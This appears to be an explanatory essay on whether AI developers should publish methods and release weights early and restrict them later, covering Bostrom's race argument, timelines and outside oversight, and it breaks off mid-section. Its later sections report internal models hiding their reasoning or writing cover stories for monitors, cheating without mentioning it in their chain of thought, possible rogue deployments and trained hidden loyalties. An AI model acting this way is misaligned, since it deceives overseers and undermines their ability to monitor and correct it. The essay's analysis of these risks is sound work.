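# Short-term and long-term effects of openness in AI development

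## What does openness mean in AI development, and who wants it to change over time?

Openness in AI development means publishing research, code or training data, letting people download finished models, or disclosing what systems can do and what the developer plans next. Large companies shared a good deal for much of the 2010s. Nick Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code.

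Many people in the field think openness does good while AI systems are weak and harm once the systems near dangerous capability. They conclude that a developer should publish and release freely at first and restrict later, which is the open-then-close policy. Judging this policy requires defining "open", which can refer to several quite different acts, and specifying when "later" begins.

### The things a developer can open

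To train a modern AI model, a developer writes code, gathers data, and has computers adjust a very large set of numbers until the model does its job well. These numbers, called weights, determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone who has the weights and a modest amount of code to run them has a working copy of the model.

Besides the model itself, a developer can share its methods: the algorithms, training recipes and engineering knowledge used to build it. Code and data are separate items, since a company can describe an algorithm in a paper but keep its code and data private. A developer can also share safety techniques, which are ways to test a model for dangerous behaviour and keep it under control. Finally, it can disclose its capabilities and forecasts (what its systems can do now and what it expects next year) and its goals and governance (what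 it is building AI for, who decides, and who can overrule them).

Bostrom treats openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree. Even the most open laboratory of 2017 could have been more open, for example by putting always-on webcams and microphones in its offices so that outsiders could listen in on management meetings, or by hiring out its staff to help rival groups. Nobody was proposing these measures, but they show that no developer is close to being "fully open".

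Viktoriya Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, offers a simpler division. It classes papers, data and source code as technical information, and goals, forecasts, timelines and the membership of ethics boards as strategic information. The division is useful because a developer can decide separately how open to be about each, and can tell the public what a system can do without explaining how to build it. The separation has limits, because a safety paper that explains in detail how a model fails may also reveal a fair amount about how the model works.

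Unless he specifies otherwise, Bostrom uses "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. He does not mention model weights in this definition. In the later debate, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judges whether a model is open by whether its weights are available. Arguments about openness from 2016 are therefore usually about methods and code, while those from 2023 or after are usually about weights, and a reason that holds for methods may not hold for weights.

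### The range of access to a model

People often talk as if a model were either open or closed. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, call that a false dichotomy, and they build on Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, who set out six levels between fully closed and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, has a slightly different scale of seven:

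| Level of access | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; the developer keeps the model for itself (Google's Flamingo) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website (Midjourney v7) |
| API access | Send requests from one's own software (Anthropic's Claude 4) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also train the model further for a particular need, on the developer's terms (OpenAI's GPT-5) |
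| Open weights | Download the model, run it and modify it (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1) |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Download the training materials too, under a licence that limits their use (BigScience's BLOOM) |
| Fully open | Download everything, and use, change and share it without restriction |

An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. People ordinarily call a model at any of the first four levels "closed", although it may have hundreds of millions of users. At all four levels, the weights stay on machines the developer controls.

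Structured access means letting people use a model through a service that the developer controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the idea to Toby Shevlane and says it lets the developer enforce rules on use, watch for abuse, and withdraw access. With open weights, the developer can't reliably do any of these because the model runs on other people's computers.

"Open source" is a stricter label than "open weights", and companies use it loosely. In software it implies a licence with few conditions. For AI, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, also asks for information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied this information. It also describes a fully open national model, which a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and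 released with its weights, data and training code. Such projects are rare among the most capable models, and most of the argument over releasing models concerns open weights.

Staged release means releasing a model or its details in steps, with time between them to watch for harm. A developer might begin with a few outside testers, then offer an API, and publish the weights a year later or not at all. Solaiman lists staged release as its own level of openness, next to fully closed, but it fits better as a way of moving between levels, since the steps can span several of them.

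### Publishing a method and releasing a model

Flamingo, the fully closed example in the table, works with images and text. Google published a long paper in 2022 explaining how it had built Flamingo, but never let the public use the model. Meta did nearly the opposite with Llama, releasing the model but withholding much of the knowledge behind it. It offered the weights for download with the code to run them, but the licence has restrictive conditions and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, the training code stayed private.

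The two acts help different people. A published method is most useful to developers with the computing power, data and skilled staff to apply it. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a paper on a better training method mainly helps other well-funded developers, who can use it in every later model. Bostrom observes that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. Copying a method from a paper is also slower than it sounds. Krakovna notes that a neural network's results can be hard to reproduce from a written description because they depend on the hardware and on settings that are difficult to get right.

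Nearly everyone else can use released weights. People who could never pay for a training run can download a trained model and adapt it, which according to CSET takes far less computing power than the original training. A clinic can run the model on its own machines and keep its patients' records on site. Programmers can adapt it to a language that no large company serves. A criminal can use the same kind of training to remove its safeguards, and the developer will probably never know.

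The main worry about publishing methods is competition, since other developers can soon use each advance, while the main worry about releasing weights is misuse. This division is rough, because rival laboratories can also study a strong open-weight model and build on it, and a published method that made training very cheap would let small groups build dangerous models without anyone else's weights.

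Some early texts therefore need translating into current terms. Krakovna warned in 2016 against releasing all the code needed to run an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability), because anyone with enough computing power could then run it and nobody could easily shut it down. For systems built like today's, this is largely a warning about releasing weights.

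### Short, medium and long term

Bostrom distinguishes the short, medium and long term without assigning years to them. In the short term, openness spreads existing techniques, and more people use them. The medium term is long enough for significant new research to be done and put into practice. Incentives start to matter then, because a company that cannot keep its discoveries to itself may spend less on making them. The long term concerns the creation of AI at about human level or beyond, and the problems of getting such systems to do what their designers intend and getting the people who control them to use them for the common good.

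The short term and the long term are stages on the way to the arrival of very advanced AI. If it arrives in 2028, the long term is close, but if it arrives in 2070, most of today's decisions belong to the short term. Two people can therefore agree entirely about what openness does at each stage and still disagree about what a laboratory should publish next month, because they disagree about how far away very advanced AI is.

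*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) also defines its stages by events "instead of time elapsed". The near term is early use and experiment. The mid term is wide adoption, with existing technology scaling up predictably. The long term begins with a technical advance that makes AI dramatically more capable, perhaps a new paradigm or a departure from present designs. This scheme is close to Bostrom's, but the two could differ if developers reached human-level AI just by making existing designs larger, with no identifiable breakthrough. Bostrom's long term would have arrived, while under the other scheme one could argue either way. Developers waiting for a visible breakthrough before closing their models might therefore wait too long.

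A second, more troublesome ambiguity is that "short-term" can describe either the stage at which a developer publishes something or the stage at which the consequences appear. A training method that a laboratory publishes while systems are weak may still be in use when they are strong, so early publication can have late effects. Bostrom thinks this may not matter much if very advanced AI is reasonably far off, since the information would have spread by then anyway. The open-then-close policy depends partly on whether he is right.

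### Four positions

Supporters of the open-then-close policy want developers to share while the risk is low and to stop as it grows. Bostrom makes the case for it, with reservations, and in its 2018 charter OpenAI predicted a similar shift in its own publishing. Some versions replace the timetable with a test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), for instance, proposes tiers of open-weight release tied to concrete safety criteria, and no release for a model that cannot meet them.

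Others support open release at every stage, including Eiras and colleagues and Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist. Eiras and colleagues expect that, in the long term, openness will help with technical AI safety work and keep power from concentrating in a few hands. In a passage that CSET quotes, LeCun rates the near-term dangers of proprietary AI well above any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open systems.

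A developer could also be closed from the start. Bostrom gives an argument for this in an endnote, without adopting it. If going from closed to open is easier than going back, then starting closed preserves what economists call option value, the value of being able to choose later.

Finally, one can want more openness as capability grows, but only about some things, such as safety techniques, test results, goals and governance. Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is good almost without qualification, provided it does not reveal too much else. He also generally welcomes openness about goals and governance, though he worries about openness in science and code late in AI development. A stronger claim is that the public's need for information about safety, test results, goals and governance grows as AI systems become more capable.

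These positions overlap. For example, a company that stopped releasing weights but began publishing far more about how it tests its models would be following both the open-then-close policy and the call for selective openness. The sharper disagreements are about whether to keep sharing methods and weights when AI is very capable, and whether sharing them early gives up something a developer will later want back.

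### The situation in December 2026

The strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closed, and the public uses them through apps and APIs. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among closed models on 3 December and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first among open-weight models, about three months behind. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z AI's GLM-5.3 above Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines. The leading American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison is Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 74.2% on the software-engineering test DeepSWE, against 77.9% for Kimi.

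## Why might openness help early and do harm later?

Bostrom first set out the case for changing the degree of openness over time in a 2016 technical report, which became a journal article the next year. He expects openness about methods and code to do good while AI is one useful technology among many. He expects it to do harm later, mainly because developers who share the same methods run a closer race, and a developer in a close race risks losing if it takes the time to be careful.

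### Spreading ideas that already exist

An algorithm is a non-rival good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. A developer that hides an algorithm after paying to discover it denies people a benefit it could have provided at almost no extra cost. Bostrom therefore expects sharing to do good in the near term, though he thinks the effect is small because researchers had already published so much.

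He also considers weapons, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Ideally developers would share everything except harmful applications, and he would keep the code for autonomous weapons closed. But developers can rarely make that choice in basic research, since hospitals and armies can use the same general learning method. He judges that faster progress will probably do more good than harm in the short and medium term, largely because earlier technologies did, which is a reasonable guess as long as AI resembles them.

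### Paying for new ideas

Bostrom's worry about medium-term incentives comes from a tradition that goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In this view, monopoly profits make products more expensive today, but the prospect of earning them gives companies a reason to fund research. Cheap access might make up for a slight slowdown in research, but a large slowdown would soon outweigh the benefits of access.

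Developers can still get some of the rewards from ideas they share. Rivals need time to copy an idea, so its originator keeps a head start. A company can also own something that the idea makes more valuable, as in Bostrom's example of a mining company that profits from using a new extraction technique on its own ore deposits even if every competitor copies it. Researchers like to publish, so openness helps a laboratory hire. Openness also saves effort because laboratories stop repeating one another's work and don't have to negotiate rights to overlapping patents.

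How openness affects the speed of AI progress depends partly on whether it is compulsory. If a law or a professional norm makes every developer share, all of them can expect to earn less from research, and Bostrom cannot say whether progress would speed up or slow down. If one laboratory chooses to share, progress probably speeds up, because its rivals gain its ideas and keep their own incentives to do research. Even this is uncertain, because in a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, a philanthropist who gives innovations away can displace so much commercial research that growth falls. The open-then-close policy is usually proposed for individual developers, so the more favourable analysis, of voluntary sharing, is the relevant one.

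### Faster progress

Bostrom's two long-term problems are the control problem (getting very advanced AI to do what its designers intend) and the political problem (getting those who have it to use it for the common good). He thinks openness may affect them by speeding up AI development, making the race between developers closer, and involving more outsiders.

Faster AI development leaves less time to solve the control problem. Bostrom doubts that openness would speed up safety research as much as work on making AI more capable, because safety researchers are likely to share most of their work anyway. On the other hand, advanced AI that arrived sooner might prevent other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He gives speed little weight overall, because somewhat more openness would change the arrival date only modestly.

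### A closer race

The race matters much more to him. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, gives figures that suggest a lead in methods can be worth a great deal. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A laboratory that alone had the latest year's methods could match its rivals with about a third of their computing power, and it would lose this advantage by publishing.

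A developer that loses its advantage also loses the option to pause. Suppose developers can't build a necessary part of the controls until the rest of the system exists, because the design depends on how the system turned out. In Bostrom's example, this work takes six months. A developer with a nine-month lead (the leads here are illustrative, not his) can do the work and still be three months ahead. A developer with a two-month lead would finish four months behind, so it must either skip the work and launch an unsafe system or do the work while a less careful rival launches one first. Even a developer that cares a great deal about safety may then decide that pausing would achieve nothing.

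Having more competitors also makes it less likely that all of them will wait. If each independently had a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all of them waited would be 73% with three competitors and 35% with ten. Real developers would watch one another, and some might wait if they saw others waiting. But Bostrom points out that larger groups also find it harder to agree.

A close race also removes the option to accept a slower but safer system. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The careful developer would be at a disadvantage even if both systems were ready on the same day. A developer or coalition well ahead in technology or computing power could accept this disadvantage for a while. It could use that time to look for a safe design that runs at full speed, or to negotiate an agreement that nobody will run the unsafe kind.

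Publishing methods may not always make the race closer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that some innovations save more computing power in larger training runs, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Publishing such a method helps rich developers most and may widen their lead over poor ones. But it would still make the race closer among rich developers, and that race determines whether the leader can pause.

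Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues that AI companies have few important secrets about their methods. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. If this is right, publishing methods would do less damage than Bostrom feared, and keeping them secret was already giving the leading companies little room to pause.

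The political effects are mixed. A closer race makes it less likely that one group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, a reason Elon Musk gave for founding OpenAI. Openness also helps small groups. In a deliberately simple model by Bostrom, building advanced AI takes *k* key ideas. If a lone researcher has a probability *p* of finding each idea and a large team has a probability *q*, the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find them all. With *p* at 10% and *q* at 60%, the team is 6 times as likely to succeed when one idea is enough and 216 times as likely when it takes three. If everyone shares ideas as they find them, an outsider needs to find only the last one. Sharing ideas helps small groups less when computing power is the main obstacle, as it is for anyone trying to train a leading model today.

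Bostrom doubts that many AI systems controlled by different people would keep one another in check, as some hope, partly because developers who share methods may build systems with the same flaw. He also thinks a closer race makes a "singleton" less likely, his term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, whether democratic or not. A singleton could solve problems that need global coordination. Without one, if some future weapon were cheap to make and very hard to defend against, somebody would probably use it. He concludes that the political effects of a closer race are bad on balance for anyone whose priority is avoiding existential catastrophe. This argument is more speculative than his argument about pausing, and people who fear a world government more than disorder will reject it.

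The main long-term benefit he finds is wider engagement, since outsiders may notice dangers that a project's own staff overlook. Much of this engagement requires openness about capabilities and plans rather than code, so a developer could keep its methods secret and still get much of it.

### Existing people and future generations

How bad the late harms look depends on how much weight future generations get. If they count as much as people alive today, avoiding an existential catastrophe matters far more than getting advanced AI a few years earlier, and losing the option to pause is a serious harm. If existing people count for more, delay does serious harm too, because almost 1% of the world's population dies each year and advanced AI might save many of them. Bostrom adds in an endnote that a closer race also looks better from this point of view. In a future of enormous wealth, having some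 share matters much more to a person than having a large one, and a closer race makes it more likely that many people will have some.

He returned to the interests of existing people in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Suppose people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and 1,400 years with it, because medicine would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumed gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

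These figures compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, the best course in many of his models is to reach the capability quickly and then pause, often for a few months to a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. So even someone who cares only about existing people has a reason to want the leading developer to be far enough ahead to pause near the end. On this view, early openness becomes more appealing because it may speed up development, while a lead at the final stage keeps much of its value.

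In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of ethics at a time, and would not defend caring only about people who already exist as his considered view.

### Why early publication may cost little

A closer race does its harm at the critical stage, when somebody is close to building AI advanced enough to make the control problem urgent. Bostrom therefore thinks that "the optimum strategy may depend on time". What a developer publishes long before that stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so publishing it early does little to make the final race closer. A developer could get the near-term benefits of openness and avoid the long-term harms if it could stop sharing at the right moment. This is the basis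 for the open-then-close policy, though Bostrom notes that a developer free to stop sharing later has made no credible promise to share.

Bostrom gives no numbers, but a simple illustration of the reasoning, not his own, shows how much they matter. Suppose secrets have a half-life of *h* years, the time in which half of them reach rivals through leaks, departing staff or independent discovery. The chance that an idea is still secret after *t* years is then 2^(−*t*/*h*).

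| Half-life of a secret | Still secret after ten years | After one year | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Practically 0% | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| One year | 0.1% | 50% | 71% |
| Ten years | 50% | 93% | 97% |

If secrets have a half-life of one year, an idea withheld ten years before the critical stage has about a 0.1% chance of still being secret when that stage arrives, while an idea withheld one year before has a 50% chance. Publishing makes sense if the immediate benefit exceeds the harm of rivals having the idea at the critical stage, multiplied by the chance that they would otherwise have lacked it. A developer should therefore publish ten years ahead unless the harm is more than about a thousand times the benefit, but should withhold the idea one year ahead if the harm is more than twice the benefit.

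The policy also works only if the half-life of secrets is in the right range. If the half-life is a month, closing late achieves little, because almost all secrets would leak during a six-month pause. If it is ten years, early publication gives away ideas that could still have been secret at the end. A half-life of about a year suits the policy well, because nearly everything old has spread, but 71% of the secrets a developer holds at the start of a six-month pause are still secret when it ends. If a laboratory made discoveries at a steady rate, seven-eighths of the secrets it still held would be less than three years old, so it could have published everything older and kept most of its lead.

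Real secrets have different half-lives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some innovations to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon a better technique replaces them or someone else discovers them. A developer could therefore publish the ideas that others are about to find and withhold the rare ones that could stay secret for long. The illustration also omits that early publication can help others make further discoveries and so bring the critical stage closer, even if the original idea would have spread in time. This is Bostrom's speed effect, and it is a reason to treat the 0.1% as an underestimate of the harm.

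This reasoning applies to methods because rivals can rediscover them independently. Rivals will not reproduce another company's exact weights that way, so the argument for releasing weights early has to be that newer models will surpass them.

### How far off is the critical stage?

Ten years was a reasonable illustration when Bostrom wrote, but by late 2026 some forecasters expected the critical stage within about a year. One such group is the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that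 AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to take longer, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he doubted that AI could improve itself rapidly through software alone, without much more computing power, and gave this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years. Patel puts Erdil's chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Others share his doubts. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, cites the writer Ramez Naam's argument that no such explosion is imminent.

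The two forecasts differ less in what they imply for publishing than their dates suggest. If secrets have a one-year half-life, an idea that a laboratory withholds in December 2026 has about a 50% chance of still being secret at the critical stage if that stage comes at the end of 2027, and about a 0.01% chance if it comes in 2040. But someone who accepts Erdil's estimates should not use 2040 alone. A 20% chance that the critical stage comes within two years, when a quarter of today's secrets would survive, by itself makes the overall chance about 5%. That person should withhold an idea if its harm at the critical stage would be more than twenty times the benefit of publishing it now, while someone confident in the 2027 date should withhold it if the harm would be more than twice the benefit. Erdil's forecast therefore supports much more openness than the AI Futures Project's, but it does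 not support publishing everything until the late 2030s.

The forecasts can change quickly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecast dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they made those dates much earlier. Patel changed his mind over a similar period. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. A developer that planned to close three years before the critical stage could learn from such a revision that its planned closing date had already passed.

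### Can a developer recognise it?

The new forecasts relied heavily on a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

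METR published this in November 2026, so outsiders learned of the acceleration about a year after it began. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version omitted the specific evidence for this, so outsiders could not fully check it. Experienced forecasters had not expected the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The most aggressive of their own earlier forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

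Anthropic's staff could see the internal data sooner than outsiders, so a developer may be the first to recognise that the critical stage is approaching. But the range from 1.1 to 2.9 covers everything from almost no change to a near tripling, and a developer that preferred to keep publishing could defend waiting for better evidence. Under a rule that developers should close when they are sure the stage is near, they would probably close too late.

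### Can a project really close?

A developer can stop publishing in a day, but keeping its methods secret is much harder. Methods exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Drawing on a workshop with 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways methods can get out. Even the most valuable ideas may be easy to steal. Workshop participants thought someone could give away an idea as important as the transformer's central mechanism in a casual conversation at a party.

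They think most leading developers can adopt the basic protections now. Protection against the most capable attackers would require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel, possibly with government help. Some of these measures could take years, so they advise organisations that may need them to begin planning early. A developer that started to prepare only when it saw the critical stage coming might still be leaking when that stage arrived. Habits could be another obstacle. Bostrom notes that a culture of openness could take root and carry over to more advanced systems, and that switching from open to closed development may be harder than the reverse.

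A developer with weak security may lose the option to pause even if it publishes nothing. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps its weights. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, argued in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that laboratories should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them. Otherwise, he said, a rival could steal the work halfway through a period of very rapid progress, and the laboratory could not slow down even if its models were going wrong. A laboratory that stopped publishing without improving its security would give up the benefits of openness and might still end up in the close race that Bostrom feared.

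## Is there a case for more openness as AI becomes more powerful?

Under the open-then-close policy, the public learns least about AI when it is most powerful. Some people think this is backwards. They argue that outsiders most need to check a developer's work when mistakes could be catastrophic, or that wide access to AI is the best protection against a small group using it to dominate everyone else.

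This question is practical because the strongest models are already closed even to paying customers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some people inside and outside the companies have discussed keeping all future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

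### Checking a developer's work

Keeping a model in-house stops the public from misusing it, but the company's own staff still use it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, expects companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, including for AI research (*AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). A model with hidden aims could then influence the design of its successors. A company whose research sped up sharply could also gain a great deal of power before anyone outside noticed.

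The usual safety tests are badly timed for these risks because they take place just before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares them to crash tests for cars, which make sense because the main danger is to the customer. But staff may already have been using an AI model for months before it is tested, and a model that the company keeps to itself may never be tested.

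Even if a developer tests its internal models earlier, outsiders can correct a bias in how it judges them. Bostrom thinks people building an AI can fool themselves about its safety more easily than about its abilities, because they find out quickly if a system can't do its job, while a dangerous flaw may go unnoticed until it does harm. He compares this to the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily, in which flu researchers debated epidemiologists, who were close enough to understand the work but were not doing it. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, because everyone benefits from it, while a company's staff have private reasons to work on capability. Bostrom allows an exception for an unusually altruistic developer, whose focus outsiders might dilute, but adds that most developers will believe the exception applies to them.

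Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, has described how few people might check whether an AGI is safe. In the project's 2025 post *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guessed that a new frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it, and he expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and they did calculations before concluding that it was safe. Kokotajlo expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

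He used to oppose openness for much the same reason as Bostrom, that it would make the race closer. He now favours a middle course. The public would know what the latest internal systems can do and could criticise the developer's safety case, its written argument that the systems won't cause a catastrophe. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model in internal use, but the weights would stay secret. He thinks this would put between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower into examining safety cases and models.

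A developer could do all this without publishing its methods or releasing its weights. So far, the oversight argument is compatible with closing late, as long as the developer becomes more open about everything else.

### Why outsiders may need to know the methods

Some safety questions are hard to answer by examining a finished model. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer, and developers have people or other AI systems check it for signs of cheating. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat without writing about it. The reasoning shows no sign of cheating in either case, so outsiders need to know whether and how the developer trained on it to judge how far to trust it.

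Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* notes that many companies say they intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on the chain of thought, but several have reported training on it by accident. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a cover story for the people monitoring them.

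METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the best attempt so far to examine internal models from outside. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one highly robust against attempts to stop it. Outsiders could hardly have worked this out from public models.

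But METR could only ask questions with an obvious connection to the risk under study, according to the Planned Obsolescence post, whose author worked on the assessment. METR could ask whether a model reasoned internally in a form that people cannot read, and all four companies said theirs did not. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" An assessor in this position can investigate known dangers but is unlikely to discover new ones.

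Hidden loyalties are another reason to want developers to disclose their training methods. A developer could train a model to favour the company or a government in a future crisis. The model might behave normally in every test, but a complete record of its training would contain evidence of the hidden loyalty.

The AI Futures Project now recommends publishing nearly everything except the weights. In July 2026 it released Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together and regulate it jointly. Its supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, calls for "total research transparency". Everyone could see almost all the algorithms, code and experiments of every frontier project, and anyone could buy computing time to run experiments on the latest models. The weights would stay in guarded data centres. For methods, this is nearly the opposite of the open-then-close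 policy, because companies that publish little today would publish almost everything once AI became more dangerous.

Knowing how a developer trained a model would not settle whether it is safe. Kokotajlo points out that nobody has laws that predict what goals a large neural network will acquire from a given kind of training. Another drawback, acknowledged in the plan, is that companies unable to hide embarrassing results might do less research into how their models misbehave. Publication would help most when a particular fact about training changes how much the other evidence is worth, as with the question about chains of thought.

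### Wide access as protection against concentrated power

When Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015, he told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, because then no small group could have "AI superpower". Sam Altman, the other co-chair, added that many AI systems would stop the occasional bad actor, just as the majority of people keep criminals in check. Yann LeCun similarly argues that a handful of companies should not control all AI assistants, because he expects people to get most of what they read and learn through them.

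The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness* that secrecy protects weapons programmes from criticism, so mistakes and corruption survive in them. He concluded that an open society should do better in a long technological contest. Because this advantage takes time to build up, it is a weaker reason to publish if the contest might be over in a year or two.

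*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) answered Musk and Altman within days of OpenAI's launch. It imagines a race between Dr. Good, who wants to test a powerful AI for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes her work before the tests are complete, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the system on. Openness therefore lets the most careless person with enough computing power decide when the AI is first run.

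Alexander assumed that AI would go from weak to superhuman very quickly and would be hard to control. He accepted that if it improved slowly and was easy to control, there would be many AI systems of about the same strength, and OpenAI's approach would make the most sense. Progress since then has been slower than in his example, in which an AI goes from being as clever as a cow to building a ring around the sun in a month, and this slower pace favours wide access. But his worry about control looks stronger now, since Mills's sources described the latest internal models as difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain in tests. Spreading AI widely does little to balance power between people if they cannot control it.

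Bostrom has other reasons, besides the risk of a shared flaw, to doubt that AI systems would keep one another in check. He points out that competition among modern humans did not protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet with them. AI systems could also fail together through unplanned interactions, as much simpler trading programs did in the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. He can imagine AI systems competing to serve people as companies do, but only if a state is strong enough to make them obey the law. Without such a state, people might resemble the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to side with whichever great power seemed likely to win.

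These are good reasons to doubt that wide access would keep people safe, but concentrated power could still do harm. Alexander thought governments would break up any company that became too strong, and he worried much less about Google ruling the world than about human extinction. Kokotajlo explains why governments might not step in. A project's leaders would have good reason to involve the president early, so that the White House would see a later whistleblower as a traitor. The government would then be part of the small group it was supposed to restrain. Kokotajlo once hoped well-meaning people would get to AGI first, but he now thinks even they would be tempted to abuse their power.

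How far openness spreads power depends on what a developer opens. If developers share their methods, computing power remains the main advantage, so Bostrom expects that control of AI would then follow existing wealth and political power more closely. This might be better than control by whichever laboratory had the luckiest breakthrough, but it falls far short of Musk's hope of giving AI to everyone. Open weights reach far more people, including Dr. Amoral.

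Plan A aims for something in between, with published methods but no downloadable weights. The published methods would help companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, and people who distrusted one company's AI could switch to another's. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents the proposal as a positive vision, although the plan would make public the kind of research Alexander wanted to keep secret in 2015. The two positions can be reconciled because governments would limit how fast anyone could go under Plan A, so Dr. Amoral could read the research but could not legally race ahead with it.

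### Does disclosure make the race more dangerous?

A developer that publishes its methods can lose the option to pause. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a model in which even a developer that discloses only what its systems can do might increase the danger.

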